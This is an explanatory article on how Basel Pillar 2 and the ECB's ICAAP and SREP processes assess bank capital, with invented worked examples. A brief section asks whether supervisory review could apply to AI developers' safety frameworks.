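# Basel Pillar 2: how supervisors review banks' own risk assessments, and whether AI regulators could do the same

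## Bank capital, the three pillars and the origins of supervisory review

Pillar 2 is the part of the international bank rules under which each bank works out how much capital its own risks call for and a supervisor checks the answer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from around the world, writes and revises these rules, known as the Basel framework. The framework has three pillars. Pillar 1 uses formulas to set each bank's minimum capital, Pillar 2 is the supervisor's review, and Pillar 3 requires banks to publish figures on their capital and risks so that investors can judge them. The rules have no legal force until governments, or in Europe the EU, write them into law. Pillar 2 leaves lawmakers far more room than Pillar 1 does because it is a short list of principles. The Basel Committee's *Overview of Pillar 2 supervisory review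 practices and approaches* (2019) describes these principles as deliberately free of prescriptive guidance, so that each country can fit them to its own banks.

### What capital is and why it absorbs losses

Capital is the money that a bank's owners have put into it or left in it. Supervisors speak of a bank "holding" capital, which suggests cash in a vault, but the word describes where the bank's funding came from and not what the bank did with it. For the large euro-area banks, Buch (2025), in *Reviewing the Pillar 2 requirement methodology*, put deposits at 64% of funding, bonds at 17% and capital at 7%, with derivatives and other liabilities making up the rest. (Claudia Buch chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank, the ECB.)

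A bank owes its depositors and bondholders a fixed sum, whatever happens to its loans. Shareholders own only what remains after the bank has paid everyone else, so when a borrower defaults, the loss reduces their part first. Bondholders and depositors bear losses only once that part is gone.

Some kinds of capital absorb losses better than others. The best is Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), which the Basel Committee defines as mainly ordinary shares, the premium investors paid over their face value, and retained profits. Two wider classes, Tier 1 and total capital, also include certain debt-like instruments that can absorb losses.

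Banks left to themselves would use less capital than is good for everyone else. Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy give the usual reasons in *Understanding the banking sector capital framework in the European Union*. Tax rules favour debt over shares, and lenders accept a low rate from a bank that they expect the state to rescue. Debt therefore looks cheap to the bank, partly because somebody else carries the risk.

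### Risk-weighted assets and the 8% minimum

How much capital a bank needs depends on what it has done with its money. Pillar 1 accounts for this by multiplying each asset by a weight for its riskiness and adding up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA). The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* requires total capital of at least 8% of RWA, Tier 1 capital of at least 6% and CET1 of at least 4.5%. On top of these minimums, all banks are subject to a capital conservation buffer of CET1 equal to 2.5% of RWA.

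An invented bank has €1,000 million of assets. The weights below come from the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the method for banks that do not use their own models.

| Asset | Amount (€m) | Risk weight | RWA (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds with a rating of AA– or better | 400 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to larger companies without a credit rating | 500 | 100% | 500 |
| Loans to unrated companies with yearly sales of €50m or less | 100 | 85% | 85 |
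| Total | 1,000 | | 585 |

The bank's minimum capital is 8% of its €585 million of RWA, or €46.8 million. (A real bank would also have to add amounts for trading losses and for operational failures such as fraud.) Suppose the bank has exactly €46.8 million of capital and owes the other €953.2 million to depositors and bondholders. If its company loans lose €30 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss. The bank then has €16.8 million of capital against RWA of €555 million, or about 3%, so it is below the minimum but can still pay its debts. A loss of €60 million would wipe out the shareholders and leave the creditors to bear €13.2 million.

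Banks may also calculate the weights with their own models if the supervisor approves, so even the formulas contain some self-assessment. The results varied so much between banks that the Committee limited its reliance on them by requiring a bank's RWA to be at least 72.5% of the figure that the standard weights give. For the invented bank, this floor would be €424 million.

### What the formulas leave out

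A bank can fully meet its Pillar 1 requirements and still be badly exposed, because the formulas cover some risks only in part or not at all. Buch says the main gaps are the effect of unexpected interest-rate changes, shortcomings in risk controls and weak business models. Concentration risk is another gap.

*Concentration.* The invented bank's €500 million of company loans might be spread over a thousand firms in twenty industries, or might all have gone to ten property developers in one city. RWA is €500 million in both cases. *Pillar 2 and Beyond* (2020), the Toronto Centre's guide for supervisors, points out that the weights make sense only for a reasonably well-spread portfolio. A separate Basel rule caps the size of any one exposure, but it doesn't limit the number of large exposures or total lending to one region or industry. Thousands of small loans can also be concentrated if they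 are secured by similar collateral, such as houses in one town.

*Interest-rate risk in the banking book.* The banking book is everything a bank does not hold for trading. Government bonds there have a weight of zero in the table because the government will almost certainly repay, but their price can still fall. If the €400 million of bonds pay 3% for ten years and market rates rise from 3% to 4%, they lose about 8% of their market value, or €32 million, which is more than two-thirds of the bank's capital. The bank may never realise this loss if it holds the bonds until they mature, but it will if depositors leave and it has to sell them. Falling rates are also a risk, because a bank with floating-rate loans and fixed-rate deposits then earns less. The Basel Committee has discussed moving interest-rate risk in the banking book into Pillar 1 but has kept it in Pillar 2.

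Weak controls can make risk weights inaccurate, because the weights depend on what the bank knows about its borrowers and on someone at the bank noticing when that information is wrong. Two banks with identical loans have the same risk-weighted assets for credit risk even if only one has a risk department that can stop a bad deal.

A bank with a weak business model may grow by accepting borrowers whom its rivals turn away, and this growth looks like success until the loans go bad. The Toronto Centre therefore treats fast loan growth as a warning sign.

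Some of these gaps can be quantified and others are hard to measure, and Pillar 2 has always had to handle both. Analysts can put a number on concentration or on a change in interest rates, though they may argue about the method. Nobody has a good formula for the effect of a timid risk department. The Basel Committee's *Four key principles* (2019), the current text of the core of Pillar 2, says that reputational and strategic risks are hard to measure but that banks are expected to work on better techniques.

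### From the 1999 proposals to the current text

The first Basel accord, of 1988, used simple risk weights and one minimum ratio. The Committee added charges for trading risks in 1996, but the OCC, an American bank regulator, considered the approach still primarily quantitative. In June 1999 the Committee proposed a replacement. The Committee's chairman, William McDonough, who also ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, presented it as a framework of three pillars: minimum requirements, supervisory review of a bank's capital and its internal assessment, and market discipline through disclosure (Basel Committee, *Consultative paper on a new capital adequacy framework*, 1999).

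Five years of argument followed before the Basel Committee agreed the final text, known as Basel II, in June 2004. In that time it issued further proposals in January 2001 and April 2003 and ran three studies of how the new rules would affect banks' capital. *The evolution of the Pillar 2 framework for banks*, by Bevilacqua, Cannata and colleagues at the Bank of Italy (2019), reconstructs the reasoning behind the second pillar, which was that banking is so complex, and its risks so varied, that the first line of defence has to be banks' own measurement and management of those risks. The paper adds that the idea was older than the accord. Italy had set non-binding target ratios for its largest banks in 2001, and regular talks between supervisors and banks were already normal there.

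European law adopted Pillar 2 in 2006 and gave its two halves their current names. The bank's own assessment is the internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP), and the supervisor's examination is the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP).

Supervisors had barely begun Pillar 2 reviews when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. According to Bevilacqua and colleagues, governments and supervisors then focused on keeping the financial system stable, and work on Pillar 2 slowed relative to other work. In its first serious test, Pillar 2 mostly served as a quick way to raise capital requirements. That was useful, but supervisors gave less attention to whether banks had become better at judging their own risks.

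The crisis also exposed gaps in the 2004 text. Gualandri (2011), in *Basel 3, Pillar 2*, blamed a significant part of the crisis on failings in supervision and in banks' internal controls. One gap was in stress testing, in which a bank estimates its losses under a severe but plausible scenario. Basel II mentioned only tests that banks ran on themselves, and largely let them choose the scenario. In 2009 the Committee published principles for sound stress testing that covered supervisors as well.

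Basel III, the package of reforms that began in 2010, raised the quantity and quality of capital. Pillar 2's four principles did not change after the crisis, and in that sense the Toronto Centre is right to call Pillar 2 unaffected by Basel III. But the text around the principles has grown, and the Basel Committee's *Supervisory review process* now includes chapters on how banks pay their staff and on how they gather and report risk data, neither of which a capital ratio can measure.

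### The four principles

The first principle speaks to banks and the other three to supervisors.

**The bank assesses itself.** Each bank should have a process for judging whether it has enough capital for its risks, and a strategy for maintaining that level. The Committee holds the bank's management primarily responsible for this. The bank has to show that its capital targets are well founded, and it should test them against events that could hurt it. The board sets how much risk the bank will tolerate, and someone independent reviews the process. The next section covers what goes into the assessment.

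**The supervisor reviews the assessment and acts on it.** Supervisors may inspect the bank in person, study its reports, question its managers or draw on its auditors' work. Because a mistake in method or assumptions can change the capital figure a good deal, the Committee wants them to examine each bank's analysis in detail. It also asks them to check whether the bank uses its risk measures in running the business, for instance to set limits for traders or judge a division's performance. This is the part of the text aimed most directly at assessments done only as paperwork, since a bank that produces a figure for the supervisor and never looks at it again would fail. The review should focus on the quality of the bank's risk management, and supervisors should not end up managing the bank themselves.

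**Banks hold more than the minimum.** Supervisors should expect capital above the Pillar 1 level and should have the power to require it. The invented bank held exactly 8%, so one bad year put it in breach. New capital is expensive to raise in a hurry, and a breach may force the supervisor to act. The Committee adds that Pillar 1 leaves out some risks, whether specific to one bank or affecting a whole economy. For the euro area, *Understanding the EU banking sector’s capital framework* (Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy, 2026) puts the CET1 ratio that the largest banks must or should meet in 2026 at about 11.2% of RWA, against the Basel minimum of 4.5%. Most of the difference consists of various buffers, and part of it is the bank-specific add-on that European law has made binding, which a later section covers.

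Supervisors should act before a bank's capital falls below the level its risks call for, and insist that the bank restore it quickly if it does. The Basel Committee lists several measures, including closer monitoring, limits on dividends, a plan to restore capital and an order to raise more capital immediately, and leaves the choice to the supervisor.

Although all four principles are phrased in terms of capital, the Committee says that capital is not "a substitute for addressing fundamentally inadequate control or risk management processes". A supervisor who finds a poor control should have the bank fix it, and can also ask for tighter internal limits or larger provisions against bad loans. Because a new data system, for example, may take years to build, the Committee allows a temporary capital increase while the work goes on. The supervisor can lift it after seeing that the repair is effective.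 The increase protects creditors in the meantime and gives the bank a reason to finish, but the supervisor still has to check that the bank fixes the control.

### The parallel with AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI systems have begun to produce self-assessments, and some new laws require them. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its systems for (help with making a biological weapon, for example) and what safeguards it will apply at each capability threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that must persuade a reader who may doubt it that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. This arrangement resembles Pillar 2, in which a firm judges its own risks and an official checks the judgement. Bank supervisors have done this for about twenty years, with access to the firms, legal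 powers and a common unit, capital, in which they can express much of what they find. Does the check make banks assess their risks honestly and behave differently? How much of it would carry over to firms that hold no capital against the harms their systems could cause?

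## How a bank assesses its own capital needs

Under EU law, each bank makes the first assessment of how much capital it needs. Article 73 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to maintain the amount of capital "that they consider adequate to cover the nature and level of the risks". Banks determine that amount through the internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP).

The ECB (2026) explains what it expects from the largest euro-area banks in its *Guide to the internal capital adequacy assessment process*. When the ECB (2018) published the first final version, it made clear that the guide is not legally binding, though supervisors have used it to judge banks since January 2019. The guide has seven principles:

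1. The board is responsible for the ICAAP.
2. The bank uses the ICAAP in running its business.
3. The bank checks its capital from two perspectives, so that it can stay in business.
4. The bank identifies all its material risks.
5. The bank defines clearly what it counts as capital, and counts only capital of high quality.
6. The bank measures risk with adequate and consistent methods, which someone independent validates.
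7. The bank runs regular stress tests.

The ECB doesn't prescribe a method for assessing capital needs. A bank may adapt the Pillar 1 formulas, build a statistical model or work from scenarios, but it has to show that its choice suits its business. It should not use any model that its own staff don't fully understand, including one it has bought.

### Two perspectives on the same bank

Under the *normative perspective*, the bank asks whether it will meet all its legal and supervisory capital requirements over at least the next three years. It uses the quantities in the rules, such as CET1, RWA and accounting profit. Under the *economic perspective*, it asks whether its own resources would cover the losses its risks could cause. It values assets and liabilities at what they are worth today, even if the accounts show different values.

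The ECB illustrates the difference with a bank whose government bonds are worth €100 million less than the figure in its accounts. From the economic perspective, the bank has already lost the whole €100 million and deducts it from its capital. From the normative perspective, the bank counts only the part of the loss that will reach its accounts during the planning period, for example €10 million in the first year and €20 million in the second.

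The bank should use each perspective to correct the other. The bond loss belongs in the capital plan because the bank may have to sell the bonds. The capital plan can also correct the bank's model of market risk, for example when the plan includes a stock-market crash but the model rests on data from calm years. If the crash would cost the bank far more than the model allows for, the bank has to raise the model's figure or set aside extra capital.

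A bank can't simply pick the stricter perspective, because which one is stricter differs between banks and changes over time. The ECB's *Report on banks' ICAAP practices* (2020) studied 37 banks' assessments in depth and compared capital figures for a larger group. By the banks' own economic measures, their risks used up an average of 58% of their available capital, ranging from about 8% to 100%. Their binding requirements used up 52% of their regulatory capital. The economic measure was tighter at most banks and looser at others.

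### Listing the risks

The bank starts with a risk inventory, a list of whatever could reduce its capital. The ECB expects the bank to update this list at least once a year, and sooner if it launches a product or expands a business. It also expects the bank to define its own risk categories rather than copy the regulator's. The ECB's sample list includes credit, market, operational, interest-rate, pension and step-in risk. Pension risk is the chance that the bank must top up its staff pension fund. Step-in risk is the chance that it will feel obliged to rescue a company it has no legal duty to support.

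The bank should list risks "gross", before it takes account of hedges and safeguards. A bank that has hedged its interest-rate exposure with derivatives still lists the exposure, because the hedge may work badly or the firm on the other side of it may fail. The hedge can reduce the capital figure later. Likewise, a bank that pays another company to run its computer systems has to assess the risks as if it still ran them itself.

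The board then decides which risks are material, using the bank's own definition, and gives reasons for leaving any out. For each material risk, the bank either allocates capital or documents why it does not.

Banks have a lot of room in making these choices. In the ECB's 2020 figures, which it warned were of poor quality, banks found 29 material risks and sub-risks on average and calculated separate amounts for 11. Some had a single category for operational risk and others had 14. Most banks that listed climate risk put it inside another category, such as credit risk. This variety makes banks' lists hard to compare, though the ECB did not object to it as such, because banks' businesses differ.

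### Economic capital

A bank with many loans loses money on some of them every year. The average yearly loss is the *expected loss*, and a sensible bank covers it through the interest it charges. Capital is for the bad years. *Economic capital* is the amount that unexpected losses, those above the average, will exceed only with a small stated probability over a stated period, usually one year. At a confidence level of 99.9%, the probability is one in a thousand:

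economic capital = (loss exceeded with probability 0.1%) − (expected loss)

Suppose a bank has made 1,000 loans of €1 million each. Every borrower has a 1% chance of defaulting within the year, and the bank recovers nothing from those who do. The expected loss is €10 million. If the borrowers default independently of each other, the chance of losing more than €21 million is below one in a thousand, so economic capital is €11 million.

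Now suppose the same loans fall into ten groups of 100, each dependent on one property developer, so that all 100 borrowers in a group default together or none do. The expected loss is still €10 million. But the chance of two or more developers failing in the same year is about 0.4%, which is above the 0.1% cutoff, so the 99.9th percentile loss is now €200 million. Economic capital is €190 million, seventeen times as much as before, because of concentration risk that the Pillar 1 weights miss.

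The bank's estimate of the capital it needs depends heavily on how often it thinks its borrowers will default together. Nobody has a thousand years of loan records to check a one-in-a-thousand-year loss against, so the bank has to infer it from a few decades of data and an assumption about the shape of the distribution of losses.

The confidence level also matters. The ECB expects a bank's assumptions, taken together, to be about as cautious as the models allowed under Pillar 1, and accepts a lower confidence level if other assumptions are stricter. In 2020 it found that the most common level was 99.9%, though a few banks went as low as 95% and one used 99.99%.

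The other setting is the holding period, the time the bank assumes it would have to hold a falling investment. For market risk, most banks chose either 10 or 250 trading days. If daily price changes are independent, possible losses grow with the square root of time, so the 250-day figure is five times the 10-day one. A bank can therefore cut its market-risk figure by 80% by assuming it could sell everything within 10 trading days instead of 250.

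Some risks have no established model, but the ECB does not let a bank leave them out just because they are hard to measure or data is scarce. The bank must set a cautious figure for them, using expert judgement if necessary. It must also have its methods validated by people who did not develop them. These people can work in a separate unit or, at a smaller bank, in the same unit as the developers, but they can't be the internal auditors, who check the whole process afterwards.

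### Adding the figures up

An invented bank has RWA of €50 billion, so its Pillar 1 minimum is €4.0 billion. Its own assessment gives the following.

| Risk | Bank's own figure (€bn) | Covered by the Pillar 1 formulas? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 3.2 | Yes |
| Concentration | 0.5 | No |
| Market | 0.2 | Yes |
| Operational | 0.4 | Yes |
| Interest rate, banking book | 0.6 | No |
| Business | 0.2 | No |
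| Pension | 0.1 | No |
| Sum | 5.2 | |
| After a 15% diversification benefit | 4.42 | |

The total of €5.2 billion is 10.4% of RWA. Of this, €1.4 billion is for risks that Pillar 1 leaves out. The other €3.8 billion is for the three risks that Pillar 1 covers, and is slightly less than the €4.0 billion that the formulas give. The ECB allows a bank's own figures to be lower than those under Pillar 1, but the bank has to explain the difference step by step, for example by showing how much of it comes from a different confidence level.

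Simple addition assumes that the bank suffers all seven extreme losses in the same year. The bank argues that this is very unlikely and claims a 15% diversification benefit, which reduces the total to €4.42 billion. The €0.78 billion reduction equals 1.56% of RWA. The extra capital that the bank thinks it needs above the Pillar 1 minimum falls from €1.2 billion to €0.42 billion, or by about two-thirds.

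Where might 15% come from? One simple method combines the figures using a correlation, ρ, which says how closely the losses move together. For simplicity, let ρ be the same for every pair of risks:

total = √(sum of squared figures + ρ × sum of products of all pairs, each pair counted twice)

For this bank the squares add up to 11.10 and the products to 15.94. The total is the full €5.2 billion if ρ is 1, meaning the losses move in step, and €3.33 billion if ρ is 0. The bank's €4.42 billion corresponds to a ρ of about 0.53. At 0.7 the total would be €4.72 billion and the diversification benefit 9%. Twenty years of annual losses would barely be enough to distinguish 0.53 from 0.7, so the bank's claim is largely a matter of judgement.

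A supervisor would want to know which years the correlation comes from and whether they include a crisis. The supervisor could also question the treatment of concentration, because credit and concentration losses come from the same borrowers defaulting. If the bank adds the credit and concentration figures together before applying the same correlation, the total rises to €4.59 billion and the benefit shrinks to 12%. Rising interest rates also link different risks, because they cut the value of the bank's bonds and make it harder for its borrowers to pay.

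The ECB warns banks that supervisors, as a matter of principle, disregard diversification between types of risk in their own review. Banks may still use it internally, but they must also report the total without it. Caution is needed because correlations can change sharply under stress. Even adding up the separate figures for each risk may give too low a total. Suppose a bank borrows Swiss francs and lends them to households that earn euros. The bank itself has almost no currency risk, and few of its borrowers default while the exchange rate is steady. If the franc jumps, many households can't pay, and the bank loses more than the sum of its separate currency and credit figures would suggest.

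Whether the benefit matters depends on how much capital the bank has to set against the total. The ECB lets a bank start from its regulatory capital but expects it to count only what can absorb losses while the bank stays in business. The bank therefore excludes Tier 2 debt, which absorbs losses only once the bank has failed, and subtracts hidden losses on bonds. If the invented bank has €5.5 billion of CET1 and €0.4 billion of hidden losses, it is left with €5.1 billion. That comfortably covers €4.42 billion but falls €0.1 billion short of €5.2 billion, so whether the bank considers itself adequately capitalised depends on the correlation.

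This can happen at real banks. In 2020 the ECB found that one in four of the banks it studied claimed a benefit from diversification between risk types. The reductions averaged 12% and ranged from 7% to 21%, so the invented bank's 15% is not unusual. At one bank outside the sample, total risk before diversification was well above the bank's internal capital.

### Stress tests and the capital plan

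Economic capital describes the bank on one date. The capital plan covers at least three years, with a baseline scenario that matches the bank's business plan and one or more adverse scenarios. The ECB wants the adverse scenarios to be plausible but as severe as a crisis in the markets that matter most to that bank. The ECB (2026) adds in its *Clarification on ICAAPs and ILAAPs and respective package submissions* that the economic downturn should be at least as bad as the downside forecasts of official bodies.

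The invented bank starts with a CET1 ratio of 11% (€5.5 billion over €50 billion). In its adverse scenario, it loses €1.0 billion over three years. Borrowers that haven't defaulted also become less creditworthy, which raises RWA to €53 billion, and the ratio drops to 8.5%. If the bank also has to sell bonds and so realises half of its hidden losses, the ratio drops to 8.1%.

The ECB accepts that, in a severe enough scenario, a bank may use up its buffers and fall below its Pillar 2 Guidance (P2G), the extra capital that the supervisor expects it to hold but can't legally require. The bank should still aim never to fall below its binding requirements, which are the Pillar 1 minimum plus its own Pillar 2 Requirement (P2R).

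A bank can make a bad scenario look better by assuming that it would issue shares, sell loans or cut its dividend in response. The ECB therefore asks it to show the effect of each action separately and to say whether the action would be feasible in that scenario. For example, selling a loan portfolio is harder when other banks are trying to do the same. The bank also can't count on selling the same assets both in this scenario and in its recovery plan, which sets out what it would do if it were close to failing.

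At least once a year the bank has to run a *reverse stress test*, which starts from a bad outcome, such as a breach of its binding requirements, and works back to the events that could cause it. This checks the bank's choice of scenarios, since a bank that has picked mild ones may find that a fairly ordinary recession would be enough to make it fail.

### The management buffer

Most banks aim to hold more capital than the supervisor asks for. The ECB calls the extra amount the *management buffer*. A bank with little capital pays more to borrow, even if it meets every requirement, and if it uses up part of its regulatory buffers, the law may restrict its dividends and bonuses. The management buffer also allows for errors in the bank's forecasts.

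Until this year, the ECB wrote in its guide that it expected banks to "assess and define" such buffers. In June 2026 it announced that it would clarify the point, and the July version of the guide describes the buffer as the bank's own view of what it needs. The bank decides how large the buffer should be, and it is not a supervisory requirement. The consultancy PwC Deutschland compared the two versions in *EZB überarbeitet ICAAP-Anforderungen* (2026) and found that "is expected to" had become "may" in many of the passages on the buffer. The change was part of a review of about 130 supervisory publications, of which the ECB discontinued around 40, according to the law firm A&O Shearman in *ECB streamlining supervisory guidance to improve clarity and transparency* (2026).

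The practical effect is uncertain. The ECB still reviews the capital level a bank sets for itself and gives its own view through the P2G. It also still expects the bank to have a minimum threshold under the economic perspective and to act if its capital falls below it. PwC Deutschland says it is unclear how supervisors will treat a bank with little or no management buffer, and whether the buffer will affect the bank's score. Its sister firm PwC Legal advises banks that departing from an ECB guide should not in itself lead to a supervisory reaction.

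### The board's statement and the documents the ECB receives

Once a year the board produces and signs a *capital adequacy statement* of about fifteen pages. In it the board defines what adequate capital means for this bank, gives the main figures under normal and adverse conditions, and explains why it thinks the bank has enough capital. The ECB also expects the statement to cover the main weaknesses of the ICAAP and how the bank is dealing with them. It expects the board to receive ICAAP results at least quarterly.

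The bank must also show that it used the results in its decisions. For example, it might show that a division's economic capital affected its managers' bonuses, or that the price of a loan reflected the capital behind it. For dividends, the most sensitive case, the ECB asks banks to show how their capital projections, in both good and bad scenarios, affected the payout, and to talk to their supervisors before publishing any material change in dividend policy.

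The ECB changed the timetable with the 2025 review. Banks had previously had one main submission a year. They now send the key documents by 15 March and everything else, such as new methods or validation results, as soon as it comes into use internally or in batches agreed with the supervisors. The March set contains:

- the signed capital adequacy statement and the latest capital plan;
- a template with the bank's figure for each risk, and projections of its finances and capital;
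- the document reconciling the bank's figures with Pillar 1;
- a reader's manual, which lists all the documents, marks what has changed and confirms that the set is complete.

Banks send a parallel set of documents on liquidity, their ability to meet payments as they fall due, from a process called the ILAAP. The law firm A&O Shearman reported the ECB's clarifications on both processes in *European Central Bank clarifications on ICAAP and ILAAP requirements* (2025). The July 2026 update of the clarifications dropped the detailed guidance on the management buffer. It also moved deadlines that fall on a weekend or holiday to the next working day instead of the previous one.

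The ECB has tried to keep the submission from becoming a separate exercise. It does not ask for a special "ICAAP report", and a bank's board need not reapprove existing internal documents before the bank submits them. Banks must fill in the risk template with the numbers they already use, and the ECB's instructions forbid them to change or create any figure just for the template.

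## How the European Central Bank examines and scores a bank

The ICAAP documents that banks send in each March are only part of the evidence for the SREP. In this yearly review, the ECB judges whether a large euro-area bank can stay in business, scores it from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk) and decides what it has to change. The result also affects how often and how thoroughly supervisors examine the bank afterwards.

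### The team and its evidence

Each bank has a Joint Supervisory Team of ECB staff and supervisors from the national authorities. According to the ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025*, the team relies heavily on the standard reports that banks file on their accounts and capital, because these let it compare banks. It also uses the bank's internal papers, such as memos to the board, risk reports, internal audits and the ICAAP itself. From outside the bank, it draws on auditors' reports, credit ratings, economic data and the results of the supervisors' own stress tests.

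Most of this material comes from the bank, so on-site inspections are an important check on it. Inspectors can open loan files and question the people who approved the loans. In the 2025 review, scores for interest-rate risk in the banking book changed more often than those for any other risk. The ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* attributes the changes to inspection findings, movements in interest rates and a revised scoring method. The supervisory teams had requested those inspections as part of a multi-year campaign.

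Some evidence comes from other authorities. EU law makes national authorities, not the ECB, responsible for anti-money-laundering supervision. The ECB still exchanges information with them because a bank that launders money may have poor controls elsewhere or a business model that depends on customers it should have refused.

### From draft to decision

The 2025 review relied mainly on figures for the end of 2024, although the teams also considered later events. Banks received draft decisions by the end of July 2025 and final ones by the end of October. The new capital requirements took effect in January 2026, when most of the underlying figures were a year old.

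Between the draft and the final decision, the team meets the bank's board to present its conclusions and proposed measures, and the bank can ask questions. The bank also has a legal right to be heard, meaning it can comment before the ECB adopts the decision. The ECB must give reasons for its decision. The Supervisory Board, the ECB's body for bank supervision, proposes the complete text to the Governing Council, the ECB's highest body. The decision passes if the Governing Council does not object.

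A decision can set capital and liquidity requirements, restrict dividends or parts of the business, demand more frequent reports and order the bank to fix specific weaknesses. Banks with low and stable risk may receive a shorter "operational letter" instead if the ECB has no new requirements for them. The old requirements stay in force until the bank has dealt with them. The letter can contain new recommendations and goes through a simpler review procedure than the formal hearing.

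### The four elements

The team examines the bank under four headings, which the ECB calls elements.

The first is the *business model*. Supervisors ask whether the bank can earn acceptable returns over the next twelve months and through a whole economic cycle. They look at each important business line and country, compare the bank with its competitors, and judge whether its managers can carry out their plans. Regular profits let a bank absorb losses and build capital without asking investors for more. A bank with poor profits may look well capitalised today but be unable to recover from a bad year.

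*Internal governance and risk management* covers the board, the risk, compliance and internal audit departments, pay, and what the ECB calls risk culture. It also covers the bank's ability to collect and report data on its risks. For example, if a construction group borrows from a bank's branches in four countries, someone at head office should be able to find out quickly how much the group owes in total. Supervisors judge the bank's general competence here. They assess the controls for a particular risk, such as how the bank approves loans, when they examine that risk.

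Under *risks to capital*, the team scores credit risk, market risk, operational risk (including computer systems) and interest-rate risk in the banking book. It then considers the ICAAP, the quality of the capital plan and the risk of excessive leverage, meaning too little capital for the bank's total assets, regardless of their risk weights.

The last element, *risks to liquidity and funding*, covers whether the bank could keep making payments if depositors and lenders withdrew their money, and whether its long-term funding is stable. A liquidity shortage can cause a capital shortage, as when the invented bank has to sell its bonds at a loss because depositors leave. Buch said in November 2026 that some banks underestimate this link, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026).

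### Automatic scores and supervisors' judgement

For each risk, the team gives separate scores from 1 to 4 for the level of risk and the quality of the bank's control over it.

The team scores the level of risk in three phases. In Phase 1 it gathers data and works out which risks are material. In Phase 2 a computer calculates a score from a few indicators, each with fixed thresholds. The indicators use figures from the bank's regulatory reports rather than its internal figures, so that they are comparable between banks. The ECB admits that it had to trade accuracy for simplicity to find indicators that work for very different banks, and it regularly checks them against later outcomes. In Phase 3 the supervisors study the bank in depth and may change the automatic score.

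Suppose one indicator is the share of loans that borrowers have stopped repaying, and a share between 1% and 3% gives a score of 2. (These thresholds are invented.) A bank that reports 1.8% scores 2. Inspectors then discover that it has repeatedly given struggling property developers more time to pay, without recording their loans as doubtful. The computer's score could not reflect this because it was based only on the bank's own report. The team raises the score to 3.

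The ECB calls this *constrained judgement*. A team may raise or lower the automatic score, but only within a set range, and must document why. Without a limit, two similar banks might get different results because they had different supervisors, a problem that a later section examines. But if teams could not change the score at all, a bank would only need to look good on the indicators. In extreme cases, the limit can prevent a team from giving the score it thinks is right. If the range were one step, a team that thought an automatic 2 should be a 4 could go no further than 3.

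Scores for control depend almost entirely on judgement. Among the control assessments, only governance has a Phase 2, which checks whether the bank meets selected requirements that match the ECB's priorities for that year. If the bank fails one, the team asks why, whether it has broken a rule, and whether anything makes up for the gap.

The team then combines the two scores. A control score of 2, "adequate", leaves the level score as it is. With strong controls (1), the team may keep the level score or improve it. With weak controls (3), it may keep the score or make it worse, and with inadequate controls (4) it may choose a worse score. For risks to capital, the ECB then takes a weighted average. Here is how that might work for an invented bank, with invented weights:

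| Risk | Weight | Level | Control | Scores the team may choose | Team's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 60% | 3 | 3 | 3 or worse | 3 |
| Market | 10% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Operational | 15% | 2 | 3 | 2 or worse | 3 |
| Interest rate, banking book | 15% | 3 | 1 | 3 or better | 2 |

The weighted average is 2.65. If the inspectors had found nothing wrong and credit risk had scored 2, it would have been 2.05. The average also depends on the team's choices. If a team can move each combined score by at most one step, a lenient team could reach 2.5 and a strict one 3.4 from the same scores for level and control.

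The four elements lead to a provisional overall score, which the team can adjust again. It may consider what it knows about the bank, how similar banks are doing, the state of the economy, the bank's capital plans and the ECB's risk tolerance. Supervisors therefore use judgement when they score the level of a risk, score the controls, combine the two and settle the overall score.

The final scale has eight grades: 1, 2+, 2, 2-, 3+, 3, 3- and 4. The plus and minus signs only make the scale finer, and a minus does not warn of a coming downgrade. The ECB also warns against confusing the scores with credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The best score is hard to get. A 1 for risk level means there is "no discernible risk" of a significant impact on the bank.

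### The reform of 2024 to 2026

Fully reviewing every part of every bank each year takes supervisors a lot of time and produces long lists of findings. The ECB began to reform the process in 2024, after a group of outside experts recommended changes in 2023.

The ECB no longer asks supervisory teams to examine everything in equal depth each year. Every bank still gets an annual core assessment of all four elements. The team divides the rest into modules and spreads them over several years, with shorter intervals for large and complex banks. It can put more effort into a module where it sees a new risk or a big change. The ECB combines this approach with a *risk tolerance framework*, under which the Supervisory Board names the most important risks and each team judges how relevant they are to its own bank.

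Decisions have also become shorter. Since 2025, the main text has covered the requirements, the main result and the most important concerns, with the details in an annex.

The biggest change for banks is in how the ECB uses qualitative measures, which require a bank to fix a weakness. Supervisors now reserve these mostly for the most serious weaknesses and follow them up more closely. Buch said in Reuters' *EZB* (2026) that the more serious the deficiency, the more intensive the follow-up. Banks that don't fix serious deficiencies face enforcement. In March 2026, Buch told the European Parliament that supervisors were strengthening this risk-based approach (*Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*, 2026). Europa Press reported that by November the ECB regarded the reform as complete.

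The argument for concentrating on serious findings is that a bank with forty open findings may spend its effort on the easy ones and leave the dangerous one for last. But a minor finding is sometimes the first sign of a major problem, which can grow if nobody examines that module closely for two or three years. The reform relies on the core assessment to catch such problems in time.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

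The ECB (2025) published the combined results of the 2025 review on 18 November 2025, and those of the 2026 review followed on 19 November 2026.

| | 2025 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Banks scored | 105 | 108 |
| Average overall score | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Same score as the year before | 75% | 86% |
| Better score | 19% | 8% |
| Worse score | 6% | 7% |
| Banks with new qualitative measures | about 100 | 78 |

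The average score improved from 2.6 in 2024 to 2.5 in 2025, the best since 2016. About a quarter of banks scored 3 or worse, and no bank scored 1 in this review or the previous two. Asset managers and custodians, which look after other people's investments, scored best, while many retail and consumer lenders scored badly because of weak business models, governance and operational controls.

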